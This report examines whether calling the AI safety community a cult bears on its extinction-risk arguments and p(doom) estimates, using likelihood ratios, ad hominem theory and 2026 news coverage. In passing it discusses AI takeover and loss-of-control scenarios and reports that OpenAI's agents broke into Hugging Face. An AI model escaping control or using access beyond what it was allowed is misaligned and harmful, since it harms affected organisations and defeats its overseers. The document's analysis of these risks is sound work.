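# What cult accusations can and cannot show about AI risk arguments and estimates

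## The accusation, the community and the estimates at issue

The AI safety community is a loose set of researchers, forecasters, funders and advocates who treat a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence as a serious possibility. Some critics call it a cult. In this report, "the cult accusation" means the claim behind that insult, which is that the community's beliefs about AI come from group loyalty, from leaders or from something like religious faith rather than from evidence. That claim can be true or false, and it matters most to outsiders, meaning people who have to form a view on AI risk without belonging to the community and without the time or training to check everything. Members of the community publish probabilities that AI will kill everyone, some of them large, and outsiders have to decide how much weight to give them.

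### Who belongs to the community

Many members of the community came from two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalist movement grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the discussion site LessWrong. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and they habitually put numbers on beliefs that most people would leave vague. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them are also longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in these choices. Longtermists consider human extinction exceptionally bad because it would prevent all those generations from existing. These circles have overlapped for years. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, shared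 an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

People from these movements also build the technology. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as ubiquitous both among AI developers and among those warning about it. Concern inside the companies probably extends beyond these movements, though. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories, who were not necessarily rationalists, included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

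Some scientists came to the worry from established careers elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology ever since. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, as Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. Such people remain outside the AI safety community to varying degrees. Tsimerman, for example, had written a paper on extinction scenarios with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, before that announcement.

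### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

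Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. These are claims about his colleagues rather than forecasts about AI. He has worked in two laboratories, so he is well placed to know what people there say informally, whether or not they are right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as humans intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure was his personal view, not the company's. He later said that the risk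 from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that concern there generally rises with seniority.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and much of the argument that followed was about the people giving the warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development, cited the builders' own admission of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but reckless to ignore, because the insiders see models that the public does not. Others took the warnings for hype ahead of a stock market listing. A critic in Prospect was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from, and that most had assumed the makers of a technology must know best.

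### What a p(doom) is a probability of

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term dates to a programmer's 2009 comment and began as half-joking shorthand among rationalists. Different people use it for the probability of different events, so differences between their figures don't necessarily reflect disagreement about a single quantity.

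"Doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes. The outcomes differ as well. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; a loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices about their future; and a loss only of political control, after which people might still run their own private lives. It counts the first three as failing to survive, and notes that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability.

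Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave estimates in 2023 that varied with the outcome he was estimating. In a single podcast interview, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he gave a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* included only the 50 per cent figure. Christiano later gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same period. He also said that his answers changed from day to day, and advised people against deferring to any of them.

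| Speaker | Figure | Event | Date or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Stanciuc |
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI-driven catastrophe | none given | Lichtenberg |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
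| Christiano | about 50% | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI | Fortune |
| Christiano | 10–20% | takeover, many or most humans dead | none given | Fortune |

Hinton appears twice because two news outlets attached the same range to two different events. The time period matters as much as the event. A 10 per cent risk within a decade would come to about 65 per cent within a century if the yearly risk stayed constant, though there is little reason to expect that. So a person who says 10 per cent by 2036 and a person who says 10 per cent ever are far apart, but a list of p(doom) values would show the same number for both. Cappelen and his colleagues have a few thousand years in mind. Conditions matter too, because leaving them out turns a warning into an unconditional prediction. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently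 if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

People also introduce errors when they repeat the estimates. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* wrongly credits the 10 per cent estimate to Coxon. An outsider weighing an estimate should first find out who gave it and what it was an estimate of.

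Even an estimate with a clear event and date is hard to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasters, which was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. Hinton, who called a figure of 10 per cent "not unreasonable", said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Some people, including Cappelen and his colleagues, do build their estimates from parts that a reader can inspect, so Shendruk goes a little too far in concluding that readers can only trust the source because there is no method to trust. But that conclusion describes fairly well how most people encounter these numbers, in one sentence of a news story beside a name and a job title.

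### Arguments and testimony

There are two ways to give someone a reason to believe that AI is dangerous, and the cult accusation bears on them very differently. The first is to offer an argument. Cappelen and his colleagues organise their paper around a short one:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

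The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. The dispute is over whether it is also sound, meaning that its premises are true as well. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful, or if governments ban the research. Premise 2 is false if very powerful systems turn out to have goals that leave humans alone, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do not. These possibilities depend on chips, treaties and the behaviour of trained systems, not on the character of the people who find the argument convincing.

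People are rarely certain of premises like these, but they can assign them probabilities and calculate an estimate from those. For illustration, someone who gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, and thinks destruction 50 per cent likely if it holds, is committed to a 40 per cent chance of destruction by this route. Readers who are shown both inputs, and not only the 40 per cent, can dispute either one.

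The second way is testimony, which is a person's statement that something is true, offered as a reason to believe it. Hubinger's post is testimony. It contains no premises about how AI would kill anyone, so it can't be judged valid or invalid, and a reader who moves towards his figure does so because Hubinger holds it. This is deference, which means adopting another person's or group's estimate, wholly or in part, because they hold it. People who pride themselves on independent thinking tend to look down on deference, but everyone defers constantly, for example to doctors and timetables, and how well it goes depends on the source.

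### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory has an exact way to say how much a piece of testimony is worth. It is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to raise or lower confidence in the claim.

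Suppose a hiker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a mountain hut is still open. A man coming down the path tells her that it is. She thinks a man like this would say so nine times in ten if the hut were open. If it were shut, he might still say so three times in ten, because he was confused or relying on an old memory. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

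Now she learns that he never went near the hut and was repeating a guidebook that lists every hut in the range as open all year. He would have told her the same thing whether or not the hut was open, so the ratio falls to 1 and her estimate, which had relied on his report, returns to 20 per cent. She has learnt nothing about the hut itself, so it would be a mistake to drop to 5 per cent because he turned out to be a poor witness.

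In the dispute over AI, too, a fact about a group can be irrelevant to an argument but relevant to how much the group's agreement should be trusted. Suppose that the members of some group lose friends or jobs when they give a low p(doom). This would have no bearing on either premise of the argument above, but it would make the group's agreement much weaker evidence for an outsider. People under that sort of pressure might state high figures even if the danger were small, so the likelihood ratio of their saying so would move closer to 1. Much of the quarrel over the word "cult" comes from people who have noticed only that such pressure doesn't affect the argument, or only that it weakens the agreement as evidence.

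An outsider who sticks to the arguments still has to decide how far to trust the insiders. Gowers describes the debate as a stack of layers, in which a newcomer's first objections have well-known rejoinders, those rejoinders have rejoinders, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own objections came from the bottom layer. He has since joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, read the literature and thought about it at length, but he still describes himself as far too uncertain to press a particular view on anyone. He turned to the arguments partly because he knew that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, so testimony influenced him too. Most people will stop at a lower layer than Gowers did, and some of what the insiders claim to know concerns unreleased models that no outsider can examine. What an outsider believes will therefore depend partly on how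 much weight they give the insiders' word. Giving it no weight also needs defending, because ignoring the estimates completely means assigning them a likelihood ratio of 1, which assumes that Hubinger and the others would say much the same thing whether or not the danger was real.

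## Working out what the accusation is aimed at

People who call the AI safety community a cult usually want outsiders to give its warnings less weight. They may be right, but readers can't check the accusation without knowing what it refers to, because critics use "cult" for quite different complaints. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and opens the case with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to the movement who went to prison for fraud. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claims that there is a core group around Yudkowsky and that everyone else working in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for it.

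Even if Gyges has the facts right, Bankman-Fried's fraud and people's sex lives don't make AI any less dangerous. The smokescreen remark is more interesting because it contains a claim about where people's opinions come from. If that claim were true, the agreement of a thousand people in AI safety might be only slightly stronger evidence than the agreement of the few who gave them their ideas. So an outsider should start by separating the accusation into its claims and asking whether each one, if true, would make members likely to report a high risk even if the risk were low.

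| Alleged trait | What someone could check | What it would bear on |
|---|---|---|
| A revered leader | Did members work out their views on AI separately, or take them from Yudkowsky and a few others? | Copied opinions: a large number of people who agree may amount to a small number of opinions |
| Recruitment and exit | Do people join because they already fear AI, and do doubters leave? | Selection: the people who remain would tend to agree whatever the evidence |
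| Punished doubt | Do members lose friends, jobs or funding when they give low estimates? | Hidden dissent: members may state higher estimates than they privately hold |
| Failed prophecy | Did members make dated predictions that turned out wrong? | Track record: past errors are a reason to trust new forecasts less |
| Odd lifestyles | Do members practise polyamory, take psychedelics or hold unusual parties? | Nothing |

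A trait in the first column doesn't by itself make a group's agreement less informative. Physicists revere Einstein, for example, but they also check his equations, so their agreement with him is still some evidence that he is right. Evidence that people in AI safety revere Yudkowsky without checking his arguments would be a reason to give their agreement less weight.

The last row needs a qualification. In a New York Times column that the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) published in translation, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes shared houses in the San Francisco Bay Area where rationalists mixed serious talk about AI with polyamory and psychedelics. The polyamory is irrelevant to anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but the shared houses might matter, since a person whose landlord, employer and friends all belong to one movement has more to lose by disagreeing with it. That concern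 belongs in the row on punished doubt, though, and it would apply equally to a company town where people lived conventionally.

### When an attack on the speaker is a fair reply

An ad hominem argument (Latin for "against the person") attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. In the abusive form, the critic attacks someone's character or intelligence, as in "He is a crank, so he must be wrong about AI." In the circumstantial form, the critic points to someone's situation, such as their job, their interests or the groups they belong to, as in "She would say that, she's an effective altruist." A related error, the genetic fallacy, is to reject a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Someone who rejected the structure because it came from a dream would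 have been wrong, since benzene does have a ring structure.

In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named a related habit "Bulverism" after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver's father maintains that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the opponent became so silly. Lewis thought we should establish that someone is wrong before explaining why. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, someone has to do the sum before it makes sense to accuse him of wishful thinking. If the sum shows that he is wrong, psychology may then explain his mistake.

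Lewis's rule works well where somebody can check the sum, but an outsider often can't. If the same man keeps his accounts private and asks for a loan, his tendency to wishful thinking matters a great deal, because the lender has only his word to rely on.

The philosopher Douglas Walton built his account of personal attacks around that difference. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), he treats them as sometimes reasonable and sometimes fallacious, depending on what the person being attacked was relying on. A barrister may question a witness's honesty because the jury has to decide whether to take the witness's word, but questioning a mathematician's honesty doesn't refute a geometrical proof. Walton also listed questions to ask about any appeal to an expert: whether the person is really an expert, and in the relevant field, what exactly they said, whether they are trustworthy, whether other experts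 agree, and what evidence the opinion rests on. A critic who points to bias or group loyalty is raising the question of trustworthiness and is entitled to an answer.

The question about fields is at least as pressing for AI, and it has nothing to do with cults. The critic in Prospect who complained about where the warnings come from cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage of AI constructs expertise. Someone who trains language models for a living knows a lot about them, but that may not make them good at forecasting the end of humanity. An outsider can raise this doubt without insulting anybody.

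Walton uses "circumstantial" more narrowly than most textbooks do, for attacks that point to an inconsistency between what people say and what they do. His standard example is a parent who smokes and tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child replies that the parent smokes, which is some reason to doubt the parent's sincerity but no reason to doubt the medical evidence. Anyone who asks why Hubinger still works at Anthropic, if he thinks the danger is so great, is making the same kind of reply. It's a fair question about whether he means his figure. One possible answer is fear of faster competitors, which Coxon gave as the reason researchers stay. Coxon removed the inconsistency in his own case by resigning.

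A successful attack of this kind gives an outsider undercutting evidence, which removes a source's support for a claim without supporting the opposite claim. The hiker got such evidence when she learnt about the guidebook.

Unfair attacks can look very like fair ones. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments on the idea that an abusive attack seems less unreasonable when it resembles critical questioning of someone's authority. In some of the dialogues that participants judged, the first speaker knew the subject well but never appealed to that knowledge, and the second speaker attacked them as if they had. Readers can tell the two kinds of attack apart by checking what the first speaker asked people to accept. Cappelen and his colleagues offer premises, so a reply about the people they associate with doesn't address their argument, but it is fair to question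 Hubinger himself because he offered a number on his own authority.

### How readers respond to personal attacks

Readers don't seem to make these distinctions very carefully. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how much different attacks lower people's confidence in a scientific claim, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults aged 23 to 83 from an online panel.

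Each participant read 12 claims that were either invented or too obscure for anyone to hold firm views about, mixed in with 12 decoys. One claim, for example, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, according to a Dr Martinez. Six of the 12 claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence making a different kind of criticism. For the foot powder claim, some participants read that Dr Martinez's study had no control group. Others read that he had fabricated data, that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years, or that colleagues thought him sloppy. Participants then rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim standing alone. Negative numbers below mean that people found the claim less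 convincing.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

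In both groups, the first four criticisms did about the same damage, with no statistically reliable difference among them, and the last two did no reliable damage. A sentence about who paid Dr Martinez hurt his claim about as much as a sentence about his missing control group, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the research to do more damage than criticism of the researcher.

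The results don't quite show that the participants were being irrational. Participants had only a report that some scientist had found something, so they were judging testimony, and Walton would allow them to care about fraud and payment. A fatal flaw in a study and a dishonest author could each make the report worthless, in which case the two criticisms should have the same effect. The participants' indifference to sloppiness is harder to defend. A careless scientist can easily get the wrong answer, but of the criticisms aimed at the scientist, only those about honesty or motives reliably lowered participants' confidence.

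Some people may also have gone too far. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 on its own, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A shift of 0.79, the students' average for past fabrication, would take it to 3.82, slightly on the opposed side. People might have treated a bad witness's claim as evidence for the opposite, the mistake the hiker avoided. Or perhaps they think an unsupported claim about foot powder and cancer is more likely false than true, which seems reasonable.

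The experiment by Barnes and colleagues suggests that an attack on motives can be very effective whether or not it is justified. The researchers mention that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in biomedicine. But the experiment doesn't show whether people would abandon a good argument after hearing that a cult believes it, because it didn't test the word "cult" and none of its scientists offered an argument that a reader could follow.

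### What critics of the community have claimed

In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in *AI #189*, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety, that ad hominem attacks had become the main strategy for halting the growth of public concern, with effective altruism as the chief target. There were many such attacks, but several of the best-known critics also made claims that can be checked.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the bluntest accusation. He told Fox News in September that effective altruism was the dominant culture of the AI laboratories, and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said it had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", and that the prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality". Townhall (2026), a conservative site that sided with him, quotes the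 interview at length.

If effective altruism does dominate the laboratories, researchers there may have brought their fear of AI to work with them, and outsiders should count their agreement for less, so it is worth checking whether it does. Sankar oversimplifies the history, since effective altruism took its name only in 2011 and researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s. But Yudkowsky did come to fear superintelligence long before language models existed, so Sankar may be right about the order of events. If so, the first people to worry can't have learnt to do so by watching today's systems, and their early conviction is no evidence of how those systems behave. To conclude from this that the worry is false would be the genetic fallacy. If anything, a prediction from 2005 is easier to test fairly than one from 2026, because its author couldn't tailor it to what has happened since.

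Sankar's phrase about technical reality is aimed at the argument itself. If nothing about the way AI systems work supported the premise that very powerful ones would destroy humanity, the argument for that conclusion would be in serious trouble, whoever its supporters were. This claim would do the most damage if it were true, but Sankar gave no technical reasons for it in the remarks that Townhall quotes. He went on instead to describe an ideology that had taken over researchers' minds. C. S. Lewis called this method Bulverism, which means explaining why people hold a belief without first showing that it is false.

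Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, is nearly as rude about the same people but draws a much more careful conclusion. He considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and says that the number of AI doomers from that world gives him "a lot of pause". But he also says that nobody can conclude from the movement's absurdity that AI is fine, which is the correct way to treat undercutting evidence. Marshall admits that he lacks the background to judge the danger himself, so he is in much the same position as any other outsider.

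How much he should hesitate depends on which ideas are absurd. Longtermism is mainly a view about how much future generations matter. If it is nonsense, extinction may be less bad than longtermists think, but it is no less likely, and most people would object to being killed by a machine whatever they believe about future generations. Mistakes about evidence and probability would be more worrying, because members rely on the same skills when they estimate the risk from AI. Marshall also notes, from a Wall Street Journal profile, that Coxon spent formative years in London's rationalist subculture before he moved to the United States. Coxon therefore can't serve as an example of someone whose fear of AI began in the laboratories. His report of what colleagues say in private is still first-hand, though his background may have influenced which colleagues he talked to.

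Newport, who teaches at Georgetown University, tries in his column to explain why the heads of AI companies speak so darkly about their own products. He attributes it to rationalism, though some people attribute it to marketing, and he lists rationalism's connections to the companies. For example, Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the company's first major investor, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. In a passage quoted in Zappable's *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, Newport concludes that when Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a grave pronouncement, "it doesn’t necessarily mean that they discovered frightening new evidence". He says rationalists always talk about AI like this and would consider anyone who didn't to be uninformed.

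Newport's claim is about testimony, and it is a good one if true. If Altman and Amodei would sound equally grave with or without new evidence, their gravity has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Zappable, who objects to the column, takes Newport to be implying that people who warn of catastrophe can be ignored as weird. Newport's "necessarily" is more cautious than that, but he ends less cautiously, urging readers not to fall for terrifying narratives from people who may just be eccentric. A claim about how executives talk can't establish that what they describe won't happen.

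Newport's list of connections doesn't establish the claim about talk either, because people with rationalist friends might still become more or less alarmed as the evidence changes. A better test would be whether the leaders' words and actions changed in response to events. In late September 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that, because of safety concerns, it would not release its latest model, and a habit of speech doesn't explain that decision well. Some of the alarming evidence is also public. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI learnt of it from Hugging Face, so nobody has to take a rationalist's word that it happened. Newport discusses the hacking and denies that it means AI is rising up against its masters. He may well be right, but people would have to settle that by looking at what the agents did rather than at who belonged to which reading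 group.

Those details about OpenAI come from the journalist Jesse Singal, who answers Newport in *Will AI Kill You?* under the heading "The Weirdo Argument". Singal says that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved, and that this may bias him. He grants that many people who worry about AI are odd, mentioning polyamory and sex parties, but denies that this is any reason to discount their claims. He is right if he means the lifestyles, but Newport mentioned polyamory only in passing. Newport's main point was that rationalists would sound alarmed whatever the evidence, which could be true even if everything Singal says about weirdness is correct.

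Singal argues more successfully against Newport's examples of people who are calmer about AI. Newport cited the Chinese, and American executives with few rationalist ties, such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm about AI. This is a circumstantial ad hominem, but a fair one, because Newport offered Huang's calm as a guide for readers.

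### Pinker's criticism and Alexander's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked both the group membership and the reasoning of people who discuss the existential threat from AI in a 2023 email exchange with Richard Hanania, who published it in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. In the key paragraph, which also appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker says these people share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit, he says, is to start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, until the conclusion goes far beyond anything experience could support.

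The criticism of method rests on simple probability. Suppose that a story about AI catastrophe needs six things to happen, and that each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. A reader who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely. If members of the community do reason in this way, their estimates are too high, and anyone can find the error by going through the steps.

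Someone can make almost any argument look weak by cutting it into more steps and forgetting that smaller steps are usually more probable. There may also be more than one route to the same catastrophe. If three independent stories each had a 12 per cent chance, the chance that at least one came true would be about 32 per cent. These points are about the argument, and none depends on Pinker's bracketed remark about membership. Membership becomes relevant only if he is right about the habit, because it could then explain why so many clever people made the same mistake. He calls the habit an occupational hazard of belonging to a community that prides itself on raw brainpower. Lewis would probably not have objected, since Pinker identifies the error before explaining why people make it.

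Sceptics also influence their friends' opinions. Hanania says that he happened to know two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive, Pinker and Robin Hanson, before he looked into the question, and that talking to them shifted his views quite a bit.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, accused Pinker of personal attacks and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied the charge and argued that the dangers of AI are real but that doomerism may make them worse. A Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and thinks the familiar doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the difference between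 AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

Alexander's reply to the open letter is angry, but he promises to treat his two targets separately, answering Pinker's arguments first and impugning his honour afterwards. Pinker had argued that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He said that any intelligent system is in fact good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the same process will keep producing better models. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. He also recalls a spoof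 paper which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a human.

A reader can assess these points without trusting Alexander or knowing that he is a rationalist. They are fairly strong evidence for the first premise of the argument that Cappelen and his colleagues discuss, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, but they don't show how much the need for slow physical experiments would limit such systems. They give little support to the second premise, that extremely powerful systems would destroy humanity, which is the one Pinker challenged with his point about the desire to dominate.

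Alexander makes one criticism of Pinker himself that passes Walton's test. He quotes doubts Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how much language models would improve, and points out that later models succeeded at tasks that earlier ones had failed. According to the Chinese summary, Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable the models would become. These errors are a reason to give less weight to Pinker's hunches about what AI will never do, just as failed predictions by members of the AI safety community would count against their hunches. They don't weaken his criticism of long chains of assumptions, which depends on how many steps the argument has and how probable each one is.

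## Checking the argument, and when the speaker still matters

A reader who estimates each step of Pinker's chain for themselves has little need for facts about Pinker. Yudkowsky, whom critics often cast as the community's revered leader, explained why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man who hears one surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes. The man believes the geologist and doubts the teenager, which is sensible while he has only their word. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, with references that check out. Yudkowsky argues that if the man can follow the cases, he should now find the geologist's claim only slightly more credible, if at all.

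Yudkowsky explains this with a causal chain. A true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts who come across those arguments tend to believe the claim. An expert's belief is evidence for the claim because it suggests that good arguments exist, even if Arthur hasn't seen them. Once he has seen and understood them, the expert's belief gives him no further evidence, an effect statisticians call screening off.

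Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strong arguments support 80 per cent of the true claims in some field and 20 per cent of the false ones. Experts endorse 90 per cent of the claims with strong arguments and 10 per cent of the others. They therefore endorse 74 per cent of true claims (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26 per cent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Someone who gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and then learns only that the experts endorse it, should raise that probability to 74 per cent.

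Someone who sees for themselves that the argument is strong should move to 80 per cent confidence in the claim and stay there after hearing that the experts agree. The experts endorse strong arguments 90 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement now has a likelihood ratio of 1. Learning that the experts belonged to a cult would not change this person's estimate either.

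Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can do without authority entirely. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself, even though he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books. In the comments, he named global warming as an exception to his advice, because there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them all will do even worse than someone who tries to pick the right authority.

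In the same comments, Robin Hanson, one of the two "anti-doomers" who influenced Hanania, said that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought it wiser to rely more on argument and less on authority wherever possible. If Hanson is right, someone who fully understands a published argument for AI risk may still learn something from the fact that a particular researcher believes it.

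### What an endorsement adds to a partial check

Most outsiders can check an argument only in part, so other people's opinions of it are still evidence. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that some argument about AI risk is sound, then reads it carefully and finds no flaw. They think they would be twice as likely to find no flaw in a sound argument as in an unsound one, so their reading has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

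Next the outsider learns that a group of experts endorses the argument. If the experts reached their verdicts independently, the outsider might expect them to endorse a sound argument with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. That ratio of 3 raises the odds that the argument is sound to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. But if the experts go along with their colleagues, the probabilities might be 0.9 for a sound argument and 0.8 for an unsound one. The ratio is then only 1.125, and the probability that the argument is sound is 69 per cent.

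So an outsider who had trusted the experts, and then learned that they were conformists, should lower their confidence from 86 per cent to 69, which is nearly the figure they had reached by reading the argument themselves. They have no reason to go back to 50 per cent, because the argument they found convincing hasn't changed.

The multiplication assumes that the outsider and the experts make their mistakes for different reasons. If they would all miss the same subtle flaw, 86 per cent is too high. The percentages also give the probability that one argument is sound. Its conclusion must be at least as probable, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

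### Undercutting evidence and ratios below 1

The conformity in this example is undercutting evidence, like the hiker's discovery about the guidebook. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting evidence, which weakens the reason for believing a claim, from rebutting evidence, which supports the opposite claim. If an object looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it is undercutting evidence. If a reliable witness saw the object in daylight and says it is white, that testimony is rebutting evidence.

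Occasionally a person's testimony should lower confidence in what they say. This happens when the person is more likely to make the claim if it is false than if it is true, which gives a ratio below 1. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) gives the example of a sociopath who suggests investing in her company. Her advice is worthless if she would give it whatever the company's prospects, but it is a reason not to invest if she would keep a good investment to herself and offer strangers only the bad ones.

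Conformity alone can't produce a ratio below 1, because people who ignore the evidence are equally likely to endorse a claim whether it is true or false. Some versions of the theory that AI companies talk about extinction as marketing could produce one. For example, a company might exaggerate the power of a disappointing product but keep quiet about a deadly one for fear of regulators. That theory is more plausible for a chief executive before a stock market listing than for Coxon, who resigned.

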